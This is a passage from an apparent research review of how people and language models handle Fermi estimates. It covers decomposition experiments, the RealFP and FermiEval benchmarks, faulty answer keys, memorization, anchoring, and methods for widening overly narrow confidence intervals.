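|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 | 1.3 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 0.9 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US a year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 | 0.1 |
| Bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 | 0.5 |
| Area of the US, square miles | 3.5 million | 33.88 | 1.70 | 20 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 | 0.7 |
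| Pairs of athletic shoes made a year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 | 1.3 |
| Car accidents a year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 | 50 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made a year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 | 1.7 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world a year | 4.2 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 | 6.6 |

Decomposition helped on five of the six large numbers and hurt on three of the four small ones. The average gain on the large numbers was a factor of 4.7. MacGregor and Armstrong describe it as roughly twenty-fold because they subtracted one ratio from the other instead of dividing them. Only three of the five gains (area, accidents and wheat) are statistically significant on their own.

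The evidence that decomposition harms estimates of smaller numbers is weaker. On average it made those four answers worse by a factor of two, but without the question about Argentine immigrants, the factor is only 1.2. Decomposition did badly on that question because it started from the population of the United States, a very large number that people misjudged by a factor of about two, to estimate a fairly small one. Judging by how much people's answers varied, none of the parts was easier to estimate than the whole.

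MacGregor and Armstrong suggest using this variation to choose a method before anyone knows the truth. If direct guesses agree with each other more closely than the answers in parts do, one should keep the direct guess. The car accidents show the risk. Half of the direct guesses fell between 100,000 and 1.5 million, which is fairly close agreement, and the true figure was 24.1 million. By this rule one would have kept the direct guess, because the answers in parts varied more, although they were centred much nearer the truth. (The published error of 1.86 for those answers must be too low, or the published spread too wide, since a quarter of them were apparently off by a factor of 20 or more.)

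Decomposition did little to reduce overconfidence. People who answered directly expected 38.9% of their estimates to be within 10% of the truth, but only 10.9% were. With decomposition, the corresponding figures were 32.6% and 9.0%. *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks* reports similar overconfidence among advanced programming students, who gave probability distributions for how long a project would take them. Almost half of the actual times fell in the extreme 1% tails of those distributions, and splitting the project into subtasks made no difference.

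In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers wrote the decomposition and people only had to fill in the numbers. Armstrong and colleagues also had eleven students write their own decompositions of two problems. These students did worse on both problems than eleven who were given a decomposition, though with groups that small the difference could be due to chance. Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989), in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, found that people can learn to build complete and useful decompositions for checking someone else's estimate, but that wrong facts in them can seriously bias the result.

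### The case that the evidence is weak

In 2023, the blogger niplav argued against decomposition in *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*. The post criticized a common method for yes-or-no forecasts, in which the forecaster lists the steps that must all happen, gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones happened, and multiplies the probabilities. Several writers had argued that this method reliably gives probabilities that are too low. Niplav cited a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found that few studies had compared decomposed forecasts with those of a control group. Most of those studies split a time series into trend and seasonal effects, which is a different task.

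A reader replied that the evidence against decomposition looked as weak as the evidence for it. The post is now called *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, although niplav still considers the conceptual arguments decent evidence against multiplying probabilities.

Those conceptual arguments are good, but they mostly don't apply to quantities. A probability can't exceed 1, so each extra step lowers the product or leaves it unchanged. Seven steps at 80% each give 21%. If each step should have been 90%, the correct answer was 48%, so underestimating every step by 10 percentage points more than halved the forecast. The factors in a Fermi problem can be larger or smaller than 1, so adding another factor doesn't inherently bias the estimate downward.

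A different kind of decomposition has worked well even for probabilities. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports two experiments in which graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions. They judged how likely an answer was if a related event was true and if it was false, and a formula combined the judgments. The results were more accurate and more consistent than direct answers. Because the formula adds the two cases, it has no built-in tendency to lower the probability.

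A commenter on niplav's post objected that people who have to fill in six numbers think for longer than people who fill in one, and this objection does apply to quantities. The 1975 experiment is a partial check on it, because Group 3 had to use the full 15 minutes for either version. Their direct answers were better than the other groups' on the film and tobacco questions. Decomposition still helped them on four of the five questions, but by less than a factor of two each time. The experimenters also changed the wording and order of the questions for Group 3, so the comparison is only suggestive. Some of the large gains elsewhere in the table may well come from extra effort.

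niplav is largely right to complain about the lack of evidence for decomposing yes-or-no forecasts. Three experiments suggest that decomposition improves estimates of quantities in the millions or more that people have little feeling for, and the gains on some questions are too large to dismiss. But the experiments share some of the same researchers and cover only about thirty problems, mostly about the United States. They give little reason to decompose a number that people can already guess to within a factor of two.

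### Direct answers and decompositions from language models

Researchers have made the same comparison with language models. In *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?*, Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues (2021) assembled the Fermi problems that Sentinel later used. They trained a model called T5 to answer them either by writing a number directly or by writing a small program, which a computer then ran. The program listed sub-questions, gave a value for each and specified how to combine them. Rahgouy and colleagues repeated the comparison two years later with GPT-3.5. They gave it five worked examples before it wrote its programs, but none before it answered directly.

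Both teams varied how much help the model had. It received all the facts it needed in the easiest condition, those facts mixed with irrelevant ones in the next, and only the question in the hardest. The table shows the average Fermi scores on the same test problems for the best version of T5 in each case.

| The model receives | T5, direct | T5, program | GPT-3.5, direct | GPT-3.5, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
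| The facts it needs | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Those facts and irrelevant ones | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| The question alone | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

When T5 had the right facts, writing a program instead of answering directly doubled its score, presumably because the computer did the arithmetic. With only the question, T5 had to supply both the structure and the numbers, and its programs were almost useless. Kalyan and colleagues write that running the program gave the best score in every setting, but in their own figures for the question alone, answering directly scored higher. Even that score, 0.21, is no better than giving the same answer to every question.

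GPT-3.5 did worse with programs in all three conditions, but the format may explain this more than decomposition does. Only 70%, 56% and 58% of its programs ran. If the others scored zero, as they did in the 2021 study, the programs that ran averaged about 0.74, 0.57 and 0.40, slightly to clearly above the direct scores. That comparison overstates the benefit of programs if the model tended to write valid ones for the easier questions. Both models are far weaker than current ones, so these results are mainly useful for showing that a required format can lower scores by more than decomposition raises them.

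Xia, Lu and Eisner (2024), in *Let's Think Var-by-Var*, gave the model less to get wrong. It had to propose the parts and supply rough numbers, while a program worked out how they fit together. One of their example questions is how much an Airbnb with at least two beds costs in Newark, New Jersey. The method has four steps:

1. The model, GPT-4o-mini, proposes up to four relevant variables, such as the location and the guest rating.
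2. It chooses pairs of variables that affect each other.
3. It estimates probabilities for each variable, and for one variable given the other in each pair, such as how prices are distributed at each rating.
4. The program searches for a single distribution over all the variables that comes as close as possible to these estimates, which may contradict each other, and otherwise stays as spread out as it can.

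Xia and colleagues compared the method with the same model reasoning step by step towards a direct answer. They ran the step-by-step reasoning many times and averaged the results, so that both methods used a similar amount of computing. They measured error as the share of probability that a forecast puts in the wrong place, from 0 (perfect) to 1 (completely wrong).

| Source of the questions | Direct | Variables and program |
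|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | 0.166 | 0.163 |
| American Time Use Survey | 0.094 | 0.099 |
| Airbnb listings | 0.204 | 0.203 |

Xia and colleagues acknowledge that this is a null result. They attribute it to the questions being too easy, since the model could already answer them well directly. Decomposition should help only when a model doesn't know the answer but knows other things that imply it.

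The design also made a large difference unlikely. The program had to reconcile several estimates, including the model's direct answer to the original question or a simplified version of it. Xia and colleagues note that this answer often dominated the result. When they removed it and replaced some of the model's variables with random ones, the error did not change significantly, so the model's choice of variables doesn't seem to have contributed much. The questions were also all about how cases divide among a few categories, where nobody can be wrong by a factor of a thousand. The experiments with people found the largest gains on numbers where errors that large are possible.

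### Models that decompose without being asked

A current reasoning model will usually break a Fermi problem into parts unprompted. When it does, prompting it to do so may add nothing. Comparisons with older models that answered in a single step don't show whether the prompt helps current models.

An older result on a different task suggests that breaking questions into parts helps less as models learn the task. *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?* (2022) tested models on questions about a text that take several steps to answer. Supplying the sub-questions improved accuracy by several percentage points when the models had seen only a few examples of the task. Once they had seen a few hundred, the sub-questions didn't help and sometimes lowered accuracy, apparently because the models had learned to do the steps implicitly.

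Nobody seems to have published a test of whether an instruction to decompose Fermi problems helps the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. Such a test would give one model the same problems with the question alone, with an instruction to decompose, and with a decomposition written by a person. It would keep the length of the reasoning similar so that extra reasoning could not explain the result. The instruction alone probably adds little. A decomposition from someone who knows the subject could still help, because it may contain a factor the model would have missed.

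Decomposition can be useful even if it doesn't improve accuracy. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues found that it makes a model's written reasoning a better guide to how the model reached its answer. This makes it easier to catch an estimate that is right by luck. For example, when Kalyan and colleagues asked T5 how many people are in the air over Europe at any moment, its program multiplied 10,000 people in the air by "around 10 stations in Europe". The result, 100,000, was close to the reference answer of 85,090 and scored 0.98.

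## Supplying the parts: facts, units and arithmetic

After breaking a question into parts, a model must assign a value to each part, keep the units consistent and do the arithmetic. Much of the evidence on how well models do this comes from one set of Fermi problems.

### RealFP and SynthFP

In 2021, Kalyan and colleagues collected 928 problems from websites, quizzes and Fermi olympiads, and named the set RealFP. To each question and answer they added the facts a solver would need and a short program that combines them. One question asks how many litres of water a school uses in a week. The facts are 7 days, 18 litres per student per day and 516 students, and the program multiplies them to get 65,016. Most programs have about two sub-questions, but 176 problems need a longer chain of up to ten. The team kept 558 problems for testing.

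That left few examples for training a model, so they also generated 10,000 artificial problems, called SynthFP, by filling 12 templates with about 500 objects from an online database of measurements. In one template, the problem is how many of one object fit into another, such as Olympic pools into the Lincoln Memorial's reflecting pool.

On RealFP, T5 scored 0.21 when given only the question, slightly below the 0.22 for answering 1,000 every time. A small network that predicted a number directly from the question's wording scored 0.32, which is still an average error of about two orders of magnitude.

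T5 scored 0.84 on SynthFP when given only the question, probably because it had memorized object sizes, since the 8,000 training problems and the test problems draw on the same 500 objects. After training on SynthFP only, it scored 0.13 on RealFP, well below what the constant guess scored.

### Newer models on the same problems

In 2023, Rahgouy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-4 did no better than the constant guess. A programmer, sonofhypnos, later had GPT-4-turbo write its working in Python, and it scored much higher on a sample of 100 problems (*LLM evaluation on Fermi estimation tasks*). In May 2026, Sentinel gave 557 of the test problems to a model it describes only as "a frontier LLM" and asked it to show its reasoning.

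| Method, given only the question | Tested by | Average Fermi score |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer 1,000 | Kalyan and colleagues | 0.22 |
| T5, direct answer | Kalyan and colleagues | 0.21 |
| Small network, no text | Kalyan and colleagues | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5, direct answer | Rahgouy and colleagues | 0.29 |
| GPT-4, direct answer | Rahgouy and colleagues | 0.22 |
| GPT-4-turbo, Python | sonofhypnos | about 0.57 |
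| "Frontier LLM", visible reasoning | Sentinel | 0.606 |

sonofhypnos blames the low scores of 2023 on the unusual programming language that the models had to write. That can't explain GPT-4's 0.22, because Rahgouy and colleagues asked GPT-4 only for direct answers. More likely, a direct answer left the model no room to work anything out.

The median score in Sentinel's run was 0.737, which means half of the answers were within a factor of six of the answer key. The mean is lower because the worst answers were far off. The worse half must have averaged 0.475 or less, which is an average error of at least 1.6 orders of magnitude.

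Epstein and colleagues write that language models "excel at numerical estimation". A typical error of a factor of six seems too large for that description, though it may not be bad by human standards. When MacGregor and Armstrong gave ten problems to volunteers in Oregon, the typical error was a factor of about 14 when people answered directly and 8.5 when they broke the problem into parts. Those were different questions, so the comparison is very rough. Nobody seems to have published RealFP results for the stronger models released since May.

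The model's average score barely changed with the number of steps in the reference solution. It was 0.608 on problems with one or two steps, 0.599 with three or four, and 0.602 with five or more. This is surprising because the combined error from five independent, equally uncertain parts should be about 1.6 times that from two. But only 49 problems had five or more steps, so a real difference of 0.1 could have gone undetected. The model could also solve a problem in fewer steps than the reference solution.

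The size of the answer mattered more.

| Answer in the key | Problems | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 53 | 0.391 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 156 | 0.671 |
| 1,000 to 1 million | 146 | 0.659 |
| 1 million to 1 billion | 97 | 0.618 |
| Above 1 billion | 105 | 0.530 |

The gap between the first two rows is too large to be due to chance. Notation may explain some of it. RealFP keeps its answers in standard scientific units, so five litres appears as 0.005 cubic metres, and a model that writes "5" without a unit would score 0. Answering with a percentage instead of a fraction loses two-thirds of a point. Sorting problems by the true answer also tends to make results at the extremes look worse than they are, and this bias matters more for forecasts.

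### A year's concrete in the Grand Canyon

Sentinel is also writing its own problems, with sources for every input. One problem in Sentinel's *Questions* (2026) asks what fraction of the Grand Canyon a year's worth of the world's concrete would fill. The reference solution has three steps:

1. The world makes about 4.1 trillion kilograms of cement a year.
2. A cubic metre of concrete contains about 350 kilograms of cement, so that is enough for 11.7 billion cubic metres of concrete.
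3. The canyon's volume is 4.17 trillion cubic metres, so the concrete would fill about 0.0028 of it, or 0.28%.

The model used a different, equally sound method. It estimated the mass of the concrete, divided that by concrete's density (2.4 tonnes per cubic metre) to get a volume, and divided the result by the volume of the canyon. It estimated the canyon's volume as 30% to 50% of a box about 450 km long, 15 km wide and 1.5 km deep, because the sides slope.

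| | Reference | Model, middle of its range |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of concrete, billion tonnes | 28 (implied) | 4.2 |
| Volume of concrete, billion m³ | 11.7 | 1.7 |
| Volume of canyon, billion m³ | 4,170 | 3,760 |
| Fraction filled | 0.0028 | 0.00046 |

The model underestimated the size of the canyon by only 10%, but its final answer was too low by a factor of six. Nearly all of the error came from the mass of concrete, for which the model used a range of 2.5 to 7 billion tonnes. It wrote that it had "seen estimates" of 4 to 5 billion. World output of cement is 4.1 billion tonnes, so the model probably used the figure for cement instead of concrete. Cement is the powder that binds concrete and makes up only about 15% of its weight. With the correct mass, the model's calculation gives 0.0031, within about 11% of the reference.

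To check its figure, the model gave 2 to 3 billion tonnes for China and the same for the rest of the world, which adds up to about the total it had just recalled. It appears to have split that total in two rather than made a second estimate. Starting from cement, as the reference solution does, would have provided an independent check.

The model also gave a range for its answer, a factor of about 1.9 in each direction, and the reference value was far outside it. Its input ranges allowed for uncertainty about the amount of concrete, but not for the possibility that the figure was for something else.

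An error of a factor of six earns a Fermi score of 0.74, almost exactly the median in the RealFP run. (The reference is probably a little too high itself, because it assumes that all cement goes into concrete and some goes into mortar.)

### Facts, units, arithmetic and structure

Wrong facts are probably the main source of error when a model is given only the question. When Rahgouy and colleagues supplied the necessary facts, GPT-4's score rose from 0.22 to 0.66, and GPT-3.5's rose by about as much. These gains somewhat overstate the effect of wrong facts, because a list of the right facts also reveals much of the structure of the solution.

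When asked how many jelly beans fill a bucket, T5 was right to divide the volume of a bucket by the volume of a bean, but it got both volumes badly wrong. Its bucket held 0.005 cubic feet, about as much as a small glass, and its bean was four times too large. It estimated 10 beans, while the answer key gives 5,583.

A wrong fact can also be harder to notice when there is another error. When GPT-3.5 estimated how many lives face masks would save, it counted the world's population twice and assumed that respiratory disease kills 3% of people a year. That would be 234 million deaths, but another fact sheet in the dataset gives about 55 million deaths a year from all causes.

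Unit errors can be just as large, since confusing kilograms with tonnes changes an estimate by a factor of 1,000. Kalyan and colleagues found that T5 sometimes attached nonsensical units to its facts, and once gave a city's population in square seconds. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) suggests that models don't always convert units even when they compare two quantities. On pairs such as 110 cm and 1.2 m, the models' choices fitted a rough weighing of the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units better than they fitted exact conversion. Accuracy fell when the two quantities were nearly equal. Such mistakes do little harm in a Fermi problem, but they matter when checking whether a sofa fits through a door.

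Tracking units through a calculation also catches some structural errors. The model that multiplied the volume of a swimming pool by the volume of a drop would have got an answer in cubic metres times cubic metres, which can't be a number of drops. Rahgouy and colleagues suggest building such checks into how models generate answers. A unit check would not have helped with the Grand Canyon question, because cement and concrete are both measured in tonnes.

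Arithmetic was a serious weakness in T5 but is now a minor one. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave several models problems such as finding the chance that someone who tests positive has a condition, when 1% of people have it, the test detects 90% of cases, and 10% of healthy people also test positive. (The answer is 8.3%.) Errors were close to zero, even for a small model. Models still sometimes fail at awkward calculations. In a later experiment that asked for probabilities on unusual scales such as 0 to 13, gpt-oss-120b stopped partway through long fraction arithmetic in 4 of 280 responses without giving an answer.

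The older models often set up the calculation badly. When asked how many cigarettes people have smoked throughout history, T5 multiplied 10 cigarettes a year in the United States by 10 years of smoking and got 100. The reference answer is about 10¹⁵. On the face mask question, a version of T5 with extra training in step-by-step reasoning multiplied the average life expectancy by itself.

Some questions omit information that the answer depends on. "How many jelly beans fill a bucket?" doesn't give the bucket's size. The answer key uses 19 litres, while GPT-3.5 used 5, which is just as reasonable. GPT-3.5's answer of 5,000 was still close to the key's because it also used a smaller bean, by nearly the same factor. With the key's bean size, a 5-litre bucket would hold about 1,500 beans, and that answer would score 0.81 even though nothing is wrong with it.

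### Wrong answer keys

Kalyan and colleagues acknowledge that the facts and estimates in their solutions are not always accurate. Some are badly wrong. One problem asks what the population density would be if everyone who ever lived came back to life. Its fact sheet gives 55 million deaths a year and 120,000 years of human life, which multiply to 6.6 trillion deaths. But 55 million is a modern figure, and the population was far smaller for most of that period. Demographers usually put the number of people ever born at a little over 100 billion. A model that used their figure would be right but would score about 0.4.

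The answer key to the face mask question adds 7 million deaths from air pollution to 41,000 from second-hand smoke, treating all of them as preventable by masks.

sonofhypnos looked into some of GPT-4's low scores and found that the key was confused in two cases and that the question left the unit unclear in another. In two more, GPT-4's answer was better than the key's. One of these asked what fraction of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. GPT-4 used geometry, comparing the area of the Earth's disc with that of a sphere around the sun at the Earth's distance, which gives about one part in 2.2 billion. The key relied on wrong figures for the energy. Sentinel likewise warns its reviewers that a low score may mean a wrong key, and has already found a physics question whose key uses the wrong formula.

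Such errors limit how well an accurate model can score. If one key in five were wrong by a factor of 100, a model that gave the true answer every time would average only 0.87. Wrong keys can also reward mistakes. The key for cigarettes is a recent year's sales multiplied by the 157 years since cigarettes went on the market, and a model that made the same crude assumption would get full marks.

GPT-4-turbo, a model from late 2023, scored about 0.57, and a frontier model in 2026 scored 0.606. Models improved much more on most other tests over that period, which suggests that faulty answer keys and vague questions now limit the score. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the two runs used different prompts and one covered only 100 problems. Still, the model's estimates were probably better than 0.606 indicates.

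### Remembered answers

Memorization, by contrast, can inflate the score. RealFP and its answers have been public since 2021, and its questions came from public websites, so a newer model's training data may include both a problem and its reference answer. If the model repeats that answer, it scores 1 without estimating anything, even if the answer is wrong.

It is hard to tell how much of a good score comes from memory. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) describes a test in which recent models estimated AI systems' benchmark scores. GPT-6.2 Sol, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 ordered 77% to 80% of pairs of systems correctly, compared with 64% for assuming that the newer system is better. The models did worse on systems released after their training cutoffs, which could reflect memory of the older systems' scores. But a simple statistical method based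 on names, providers and release dates got worse by about as much, so the newer systems were also harder to rank. On benchmarks released after its cutoff, Claude Opus 5.5 was not clearly better than ranking by release date.

A good test of estimation needs unpublished quantities, like the marble counts that Chuang and colleagues made by hand. Video is another source. *QuantiPhy* (2025) has 21 models estimate physical quantities from video clips and scores them by whether their percentage errors fall within a series of tolerances, which is much stricter than the Fermi score. A model can't have memorized what happens in a new clip, though it could still rely on the usual size of the object it sees.

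### Anchoring

A number in the prompt can also affect the estimate. People tend to give estimates closer to a number they have just seen, even when it is irrelevant, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested eleven models for it. They would first ask, for example, whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then how many it has. They asked each question 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one, and measured how far the answers followed:

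anchoring index = |median after high anchor − median after low anchor| / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchors did. People typically score 0.4 to 0.6. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.28 and GPT-4o 0.34, while a very small Llama model scored 0.62. Huang and colleagues conclude that most models are at least as anchored as people, but this is true of only six of the eleven, and the three strongest models all scored below the human range.

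When a sentence with an irrelevant number came before the question, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican, GPT-4o's answers differed by an average of 11% from its answers without the sentence. The measure ignores the direction of the change, so some of that difference is ordinary variation between runs.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, dealt with this by measuring the direction of the shift and adding a control that used the same slot-machine sentence with a row of X's in place of the number. They gave four small models 100 questions with nine possible answers each. All four models' answers shifted towards the anchor. One Qwen model's average answer moved up by 20% of the range of options after a high number and down by 14% after a low one, while the two Llama models' answers moved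 by 2% to 6%. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) also reports effects that vary widely among six open models.

Evidence on the latest models is thinner. Jhang used anchors a factor of 1.5 above and below the true value and calculated the anchoring index on a logarithmic scale. The prompt described the anchors as the output of a random-number generator. The small model Qwen3-8B scored about 0.95, which means it almost copied the anchor. The index was 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b and was also small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

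However, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash failed a preliminary check because they could already recall too many of the answers. Most of Jhang's questions came from a 2025 set by Huang and colleagues, who chose questions that models at the time could not answer from memory. A model that can recall an answer doesn't need to rely on the anchor, so its low index reveals little about quantities it has to estimate. According to earlier work that Owusu and colleagues cite, models that are unsure of an answer remain easy to anchor even when they are accurate. Most Fermi problems leave a model unsure of the answer.

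The anchors in Jhang's test were off by only a factor of 1.5, which limited the error a model could make by copying one outright. Anchors further from the truth could cause larger errors.

Huang and colleagues tried several remedies for anchoring on two small models, with little success. Telling the models to think carefully slightly increased the share of questions with clear anchoring. Adding background knowledge raised that share from 35% to 51% in one model and left it unchanged in the other. Having the models set out a standard for their answer before reasoning towards it cut the share to 25% in the first model but did not help the second. It is simpler to keep irrelevant numbers, including one's own guess, out of the prompt. Last year's sales figure, by contrast, is relevant to a forecast of this year's sales and should influence the model.

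## Asking for an interval

People's ranges often don't contain the true value, just as the model's range for the Grand Canyon question didn't. Psychologists have measured this since the 1960s, and some of the methods that widen people's ranges might also work on language models.

### How people state intervals

In 1969, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa of Harvard reported an experiment in which students gave 98% intervals for uncertain quantities. According to Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, 42% of the true values fell outside the students' intervals, rather than the expected 2%.

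The report, published in 1982 as Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, also covers 50% intervals. The statistics blog post *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) quotes the finding that twice as many true values fell outside these intervals as inside, so coverage was about 33%. If the errors followed a bell curve, the 50% intervals were too narrow by a factor of about 1.6 and the 98% intervals by a factor of about 2.9. The students made their 98% intervals wider than their 50% intervals, but not by nearly enough.

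Later experiments mostly used 90% intervals. Moore and Healy report in *Trouble With Overconfidence* that these contain the truth less than half the time. Expertise doesn't seem to fix the problem. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv questioned computing professionals and students about the computing industry and the students' university. On their own subject, people centred their intervals closer to the truth but also made them narrower, so the intervals contained the truth about as often as on the other subject.

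Yaniv and Foster think people state narrow intervals because listeners prefer them. They told people that the United Nations had 159 member countries in 1987, and asked which of two earlier estimates was better, "140 to 150" or "50 to 300". About 90% chose the first, although only the second contains the right number. *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) describes this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. Listeners can tell at once whether an estimate is informative, but often find out only much later whether it was accurate, which gives speakers another reason to state narrow intervals.

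In their 1997 experiments, three groups of about 44 people answered the same 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the height of Mount Everest. One group gave 95% intervals, and another gave a best guess with a plus-or-minus error. The third chose a unit size, such as a decade or a century, and marked one unit of that size, as if answering a friend in conversation.

| How people answered | Coverage | Widening needed for 95% coverage |
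|---|---|---|
| 95% interval | 43% | 17 times |
| Guess, plus or minus | 45% | 15 times |
| Choice of unit | 55% | 9 times |

The first group's intervals were not significantly wider than the others', so the instruction to be 95% sure had little effect on their width. The third group's higher coverage came from its coarsest option, which always contained the answer. Without that option, coverage was 46%. Nobody in the first group was calibrated, and even the best-calibrated person needed intervals five times as wide.

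Wider intervals still tended to come with larger errors. For a typical person in the first group, the correlation between interval width and error size was 0.76, though some of that is probably because questions about large numbers produce both wide intervals and large errors. A person's 95% intervals can still help identify which answers need checking, even though the stated confidence level is unreliable.

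### Asking people differently

Soll and Klayman (2004) replaced the request for an 80% interval with two questions, one for a number that the truth had a 90% chance of being above and one for a number that it had a 90% chance of being below. The two formats are logically equivalent, but people were less overconfident when they gave the bounds separately. According to *effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020), Soll and Klayman suggested that thinking about each bound brings more evidence to mind. In one comparison, the share of intervals containing the truth rose from 39% with the single request to 57% with separate bounds, still well short of 80%.

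Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, had people consider every possible answer. They divided the whole range into bins, such as 40–49°F and 50–59°F, and asked people to give each bin a probability so that the total was 100%. The researchers then built a 90% interval by starting with the most likely bin and adding its neighbours until the total reached 90%.

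| What people estimated | People | Ordinary 90% interval | Interval from bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh in a month | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington in a month | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years when US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

The third experiment is the most convincing. In the first two, everyone forecast the weather in one city over a few similar days, so unusual weather could have made a whole group look badly calibrated. The third asked about 16 different presidents, and everyone knew the answers lay between 1900 and 1999.

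Intervals from bins did better because they were wider, averaging 36 years in the third experiment compared with 18 for ordinary intervals. The middle of the interval was no closer to the truth. In the Pittsburgh experiment, people also gave a 5th and a 95th percentile separately. The resulting intervals contained the truth 74% of the time, the same rate as ordinary intervals, so Soll and Klayman's remedy doesn't always work.

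The choice of bins affects the answer. People who saw twenty bins instead of ten gave some probability to more of them on average (6.4 compared with 4.2), but the bins were smaller, so their intervals were still narrower. People can also infer from the bins which answers the experimenter thinks plausible.

Another method is to give people an interval and have them judge the probability that it contains the truth. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) found that overconfidence almost disappears this way, even for intervals that were much too narrow when people produced them. To find a person's 90% interval, one can repeatedly adjust the range, widening it when they judge the probability to be below 90% and narrowing it when they judge it to be above.

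Experts can also judge intervals they have just produced. The post *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a study in which experts gave a realistic lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess, then said how confident they were in the interval. The 80% intervals contained the true value 68% of the time.

Training has a weaker record. Alpert and Raiffa warned their students that their intervals were too narrow, but this had little effect, and Yaniv and Foster write that related methods also had limited success. According to *Does “calibrated probability assessment” training work?*, the consultant Douglas Hubbard reports that practice helps people give 90% intervals for trivia questions, but his data come from his own trainees. In the experiment on presidents, people who had already used bins gave ordinary intervals of 20.8 years, compared with 15.6 for people who had not. This increase of a third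 was only about a quarter of the difference between ordinary intervals and those from bins.

### FermiEval

People do much better on yes-or-no questions than on intervals. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* that people expected to get 70% of a set of reasoning questions right and got 66%. On similar questions, five language models overestimated their accuracy by 20 to 60 percentage points, so there was little reason to expect models to do well on intervals.

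To test this, Epstein and colleagues created FermiEval from 1,000 Fermi problems set in Science Olympiad, an American school competition. They used 500 problems to develop corrections and 500 for testing. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model, which the paper identifies inconsistently. Each model had to give its lower and upper bounds as whole powers of ten in fewer than 256 tokens, which left little room to work out an answer.

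On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the true value about 65% of the time. For GPT-4o-mini, the nominal level made almost no difference to coverage, which was 63% at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. With 500 questions, each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the dip at 95% may be chance. For a normal distribution, a 99% interval should be about 1.6 times as wide as a 90% interval.

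The answer format may explain part of this flatness, because a model could widen its interval correctly and still give the same answer after rounding to whole exponents. For example, a 90% interval from 10³ to 10⁴ becomes about 10^2.7 to 10^4.3 when it is made 1.6 times as wide on the logarithmic scale, and rounding turns that back into 10³ to 10⁴.

### The perception tunnel

Epstein and colleagues propose that a model has a reasonable distribution over the answer but uses only part of it for each query. In their account, this part is a continuous slice that starts at a random place and contains a share β of the probability. The model gives correct bounds for the slice as if it were the whole distribution. They call this the perception tunnel.

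Suppose β is 0.65 and the slice in one run extends from the 20th to the 85th percentile of the full distribution. A 90% interval leaves out 5% of the slice at each end, so it runs from about the 23rd to the 82nd percentile and contains 58.5% of the full probability. The general rule, if the full distribution is calibrated, is

coverage = β × nominal level

The rule predicts that coverage will level off at β as the nominal level approaches 100%. With β = 0.65, it gives 59%, 62% and 64% at the three levels, each within about two standard errors of GPT-4o-mini's result.

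But a good fit at three high levels is weak evidence, because a model that used a habitual width and ignored the nominal level would produce much the same figures. Yaniv and Foster's participants came close to ignoring the level in this way. The two explanations differ at lower levels. For a 50% interval, the tunnel predicts coverage of about 33%, while a habitual width predicts about 60%. Epstein and colleagues tested no level below 90%. Even a good fit at low levels would not show that the cause is peculiar to language models, because the rule also fits Alpert and Raiffa's students quite well. With β = 0.6, it predicts coverage of 30% for their 50% intervals and 59% for their 98% intervals, and the actual figures were 33% and 58%.

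Asking a model the same question repeatedly would test this account more directly. If each run uses a different slice, the interval should vary a lot between runs. With β = 0.65 and a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the lower bound should vary over a distance almost as great as the interval's width. If a model gives nearly the same interval every time and its intervals still miss a third of the true values, the account is wrong for that model.

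The account also implies that a correct interval can be recovered from many narrow ones. Epstein and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the 5th percentile of the lower bounds from many runs approaches the 5th percentile of the full distribution. In the example, the lower bounds are spread evenly between the 3.25th and 38.25th percentiles, and the point 5% of the way along that range is the 5th percentile. The same holds for the upper bounds at the 95th percentile, and neither calculation requires knowing β. If intervals built this way still contained the true value far less than 90% of the time, the full distribution would have to be wrong. Epstein and colleagues do not report this test, and they set aside another method because it required too many repeated samples.

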